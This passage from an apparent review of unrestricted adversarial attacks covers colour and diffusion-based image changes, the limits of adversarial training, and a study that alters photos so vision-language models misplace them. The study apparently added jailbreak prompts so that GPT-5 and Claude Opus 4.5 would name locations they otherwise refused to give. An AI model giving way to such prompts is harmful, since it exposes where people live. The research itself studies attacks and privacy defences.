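SAE can shift hue to any point on the colour wheel, yet it fooled the robust classifier on only 14.2% of photographs, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. SAE never alters a pixel's value (its largest colour component), while NCF can change both brightness and contrast. If adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on patterns of light and dark, that would explain why it stops SAE but not NCF. Running NCF with brightness held fixed would test this.

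Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training against pixel noise does little to stop unrestricted attacks. This fits their transfer results better than it fits the results of direct attacks. ACA's success rate on SCOOTER's robust ResNet-50 was less than half its rate on an ordinary ResNet-50. cAdv's rate fell to under a third and SAE's to about a sixth, while NCF's hardly changed. Part of the fall comes from SCOOTER's choice of photographs that the robust classifier labelled with high confidence, but NCF's rate held up on the same photographs.

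### Training against a wider range of changes

Developers can widen the set of image changes that adversarial training covers. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* replaces the pixel limit with a limit on LPIPS-style distance, which is computed with a neural network. Training then covers any change for which this distance is small, whether it affects colour, position or noise. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the resulting classifiers were more than twice as accurate as the next best when an attacker could choose the worst of five attacks, none of which was used in training.

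This suits attacks such as ReColorAdv and stAdv, which make small changes of an unusual kind, better than it suits ACA or NCF, whose changes are large by a similar measure. Fazlija and colleagues consider perceptual limits more promising than pixel limits, but still consider any limit restrictive.

The tests by Kang and colleagues, described earlier, also showed that training on stronger pixel noise eventually weakened resistance to other attacks, so training harder on one kind of change is risky. Hsiung and colleagues instead train on the combined colour changes and rotations that their attack uses. This covers several attributes at once, but only those the developers thought to include.

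Training on ACA's images would be the most direct remedy, but generating them is far too slow. At 125 seconds per image, attacking each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images once would take about five years on a single A100 GPU. Adversarial training normally repeats the attack as the classifier changes, which would take even longer.

A defence can also fail because it resembles others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends that developers aim for defences with different weaknesses, because attackers may otherwise use a public defence as a surrogate for a private one.

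### Vision-language models

Many multimodal models use a visual encoder to convert a picture into numbers, which they pass to a language model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about pictures. The researchers swapped its ordinary encoder for three adversarially trained ones and left the rest unchanged. Noise crafted on the ordinary encoder transferred weakly to the robust ones, while noise crafted on one robust encoder had some success against the others. The test used only noise with a limit on pixel changes, so realism again depended on that limit.

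*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested diffusion-based changes against commercial models, with the aim of protecting people who post photographs online. Models such as GPT-5 can often use the buildings, plants and light in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The method alters the photograph before its owner posts it, so that the model names the wrong place.

Their surrogate is GeoCLIP, which gives similar lists of numbers to a photograph and the coordinates where someone took it. The program chooses a false location and runs the photograph through part of a diffusion process. At each denoising step it decodes the latent into an image xₜ and computes the gradient of

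(1 − similarity of xₜ to the false location) + γ₁ · (roughness) + γ₂ · (change in edges)

It then moves the latent a small step against the gradient, with momentum. The last two terms discourage speckle and blurred outlines.

The researchers tested the method on everyday photographs that include people. They had to add jailbreak prompts for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which otherwise often refused to name a location. The table compares each model's errors on the original photographs with its errors on the protected ones:

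| Model | Average error, km | Median error, km | Answers within 1 km | Answers within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 → 171 | 6 → 54 | 19.1% → 2.3% | 89% → 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 → 175 | 11 → 41 | 16.8% → 4.3% | 87% → 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 133 | 5 → 41 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 80% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 → 343 | 18 → 26 | 18.2% → 3.0% | 99% → 86% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 190 → 437 | 60 → 327 | 6.9% → 0.0% | 76% → 51% |

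The protection hides the street where a photo was taken much better than the region. Average errors overstate its usual effect, because a few very distant guesses can raise an average a great deal. Gemini's average error rose elevenfold, but its median error rose only from 18 to 26 km, the same median as under M-Attack, a pixel-based method. The advantage over M-Attack was clearer for GPT-5, whose median error was 54 km, compared with 29 km under M-Attack. All five models date from 2025, so newer models may be harder to mislead.

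Shrinking and JPEG compression did not weaken the effect, and GPT-5's average error on a smaller set of protected photographs rose slightly, from 194 to 208 km. DiffPure, however, cut the error to 50 km, compared with about 20 km for unprotected photographs. For Claude Opus 4.5, it cut the error from 135 to 43 km. Changes made with a diffusion model therefore don't always survive purification as well as IDATA's did, though errors in kilometres are hard to compare directly with rates of wrong labels.

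This study checked realism more thoroughly than the ACA and IDATA papers did. It used a pixel-similarity score, FID, LPIPS and the no-reference score CLIPIQA. The method did better than pixel-based protection on most of these, though its LPIPS was slightly worse on some photographs. Three expert raters gave the images more than 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the original. Three people are too few for an equivalence test like SCOOTER's, but their scores suggest that the changes were much subtler than ACA's.

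Hiding the region or country takes larger changes, so the researchers masked houses, trees and plants and had a diffusion model repaint them, either freely or with guidance from GeoCLIP. Free repainting hid the state better from all five models. Gemini, for example, named the right state in 27% of its answers after free repainting and 70% after guided repainting. But guided repainting gave better image quality, as measured by FID, LPIPS and two no-reference scores.

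Repainting also makes wrong answers harder to interpret. If the program replaces the houses and trees that reveal a location, the photograph may no longer contain enough evidence for anyone to identify the place, so a model that then names a different state has not necessarily made a mistake.
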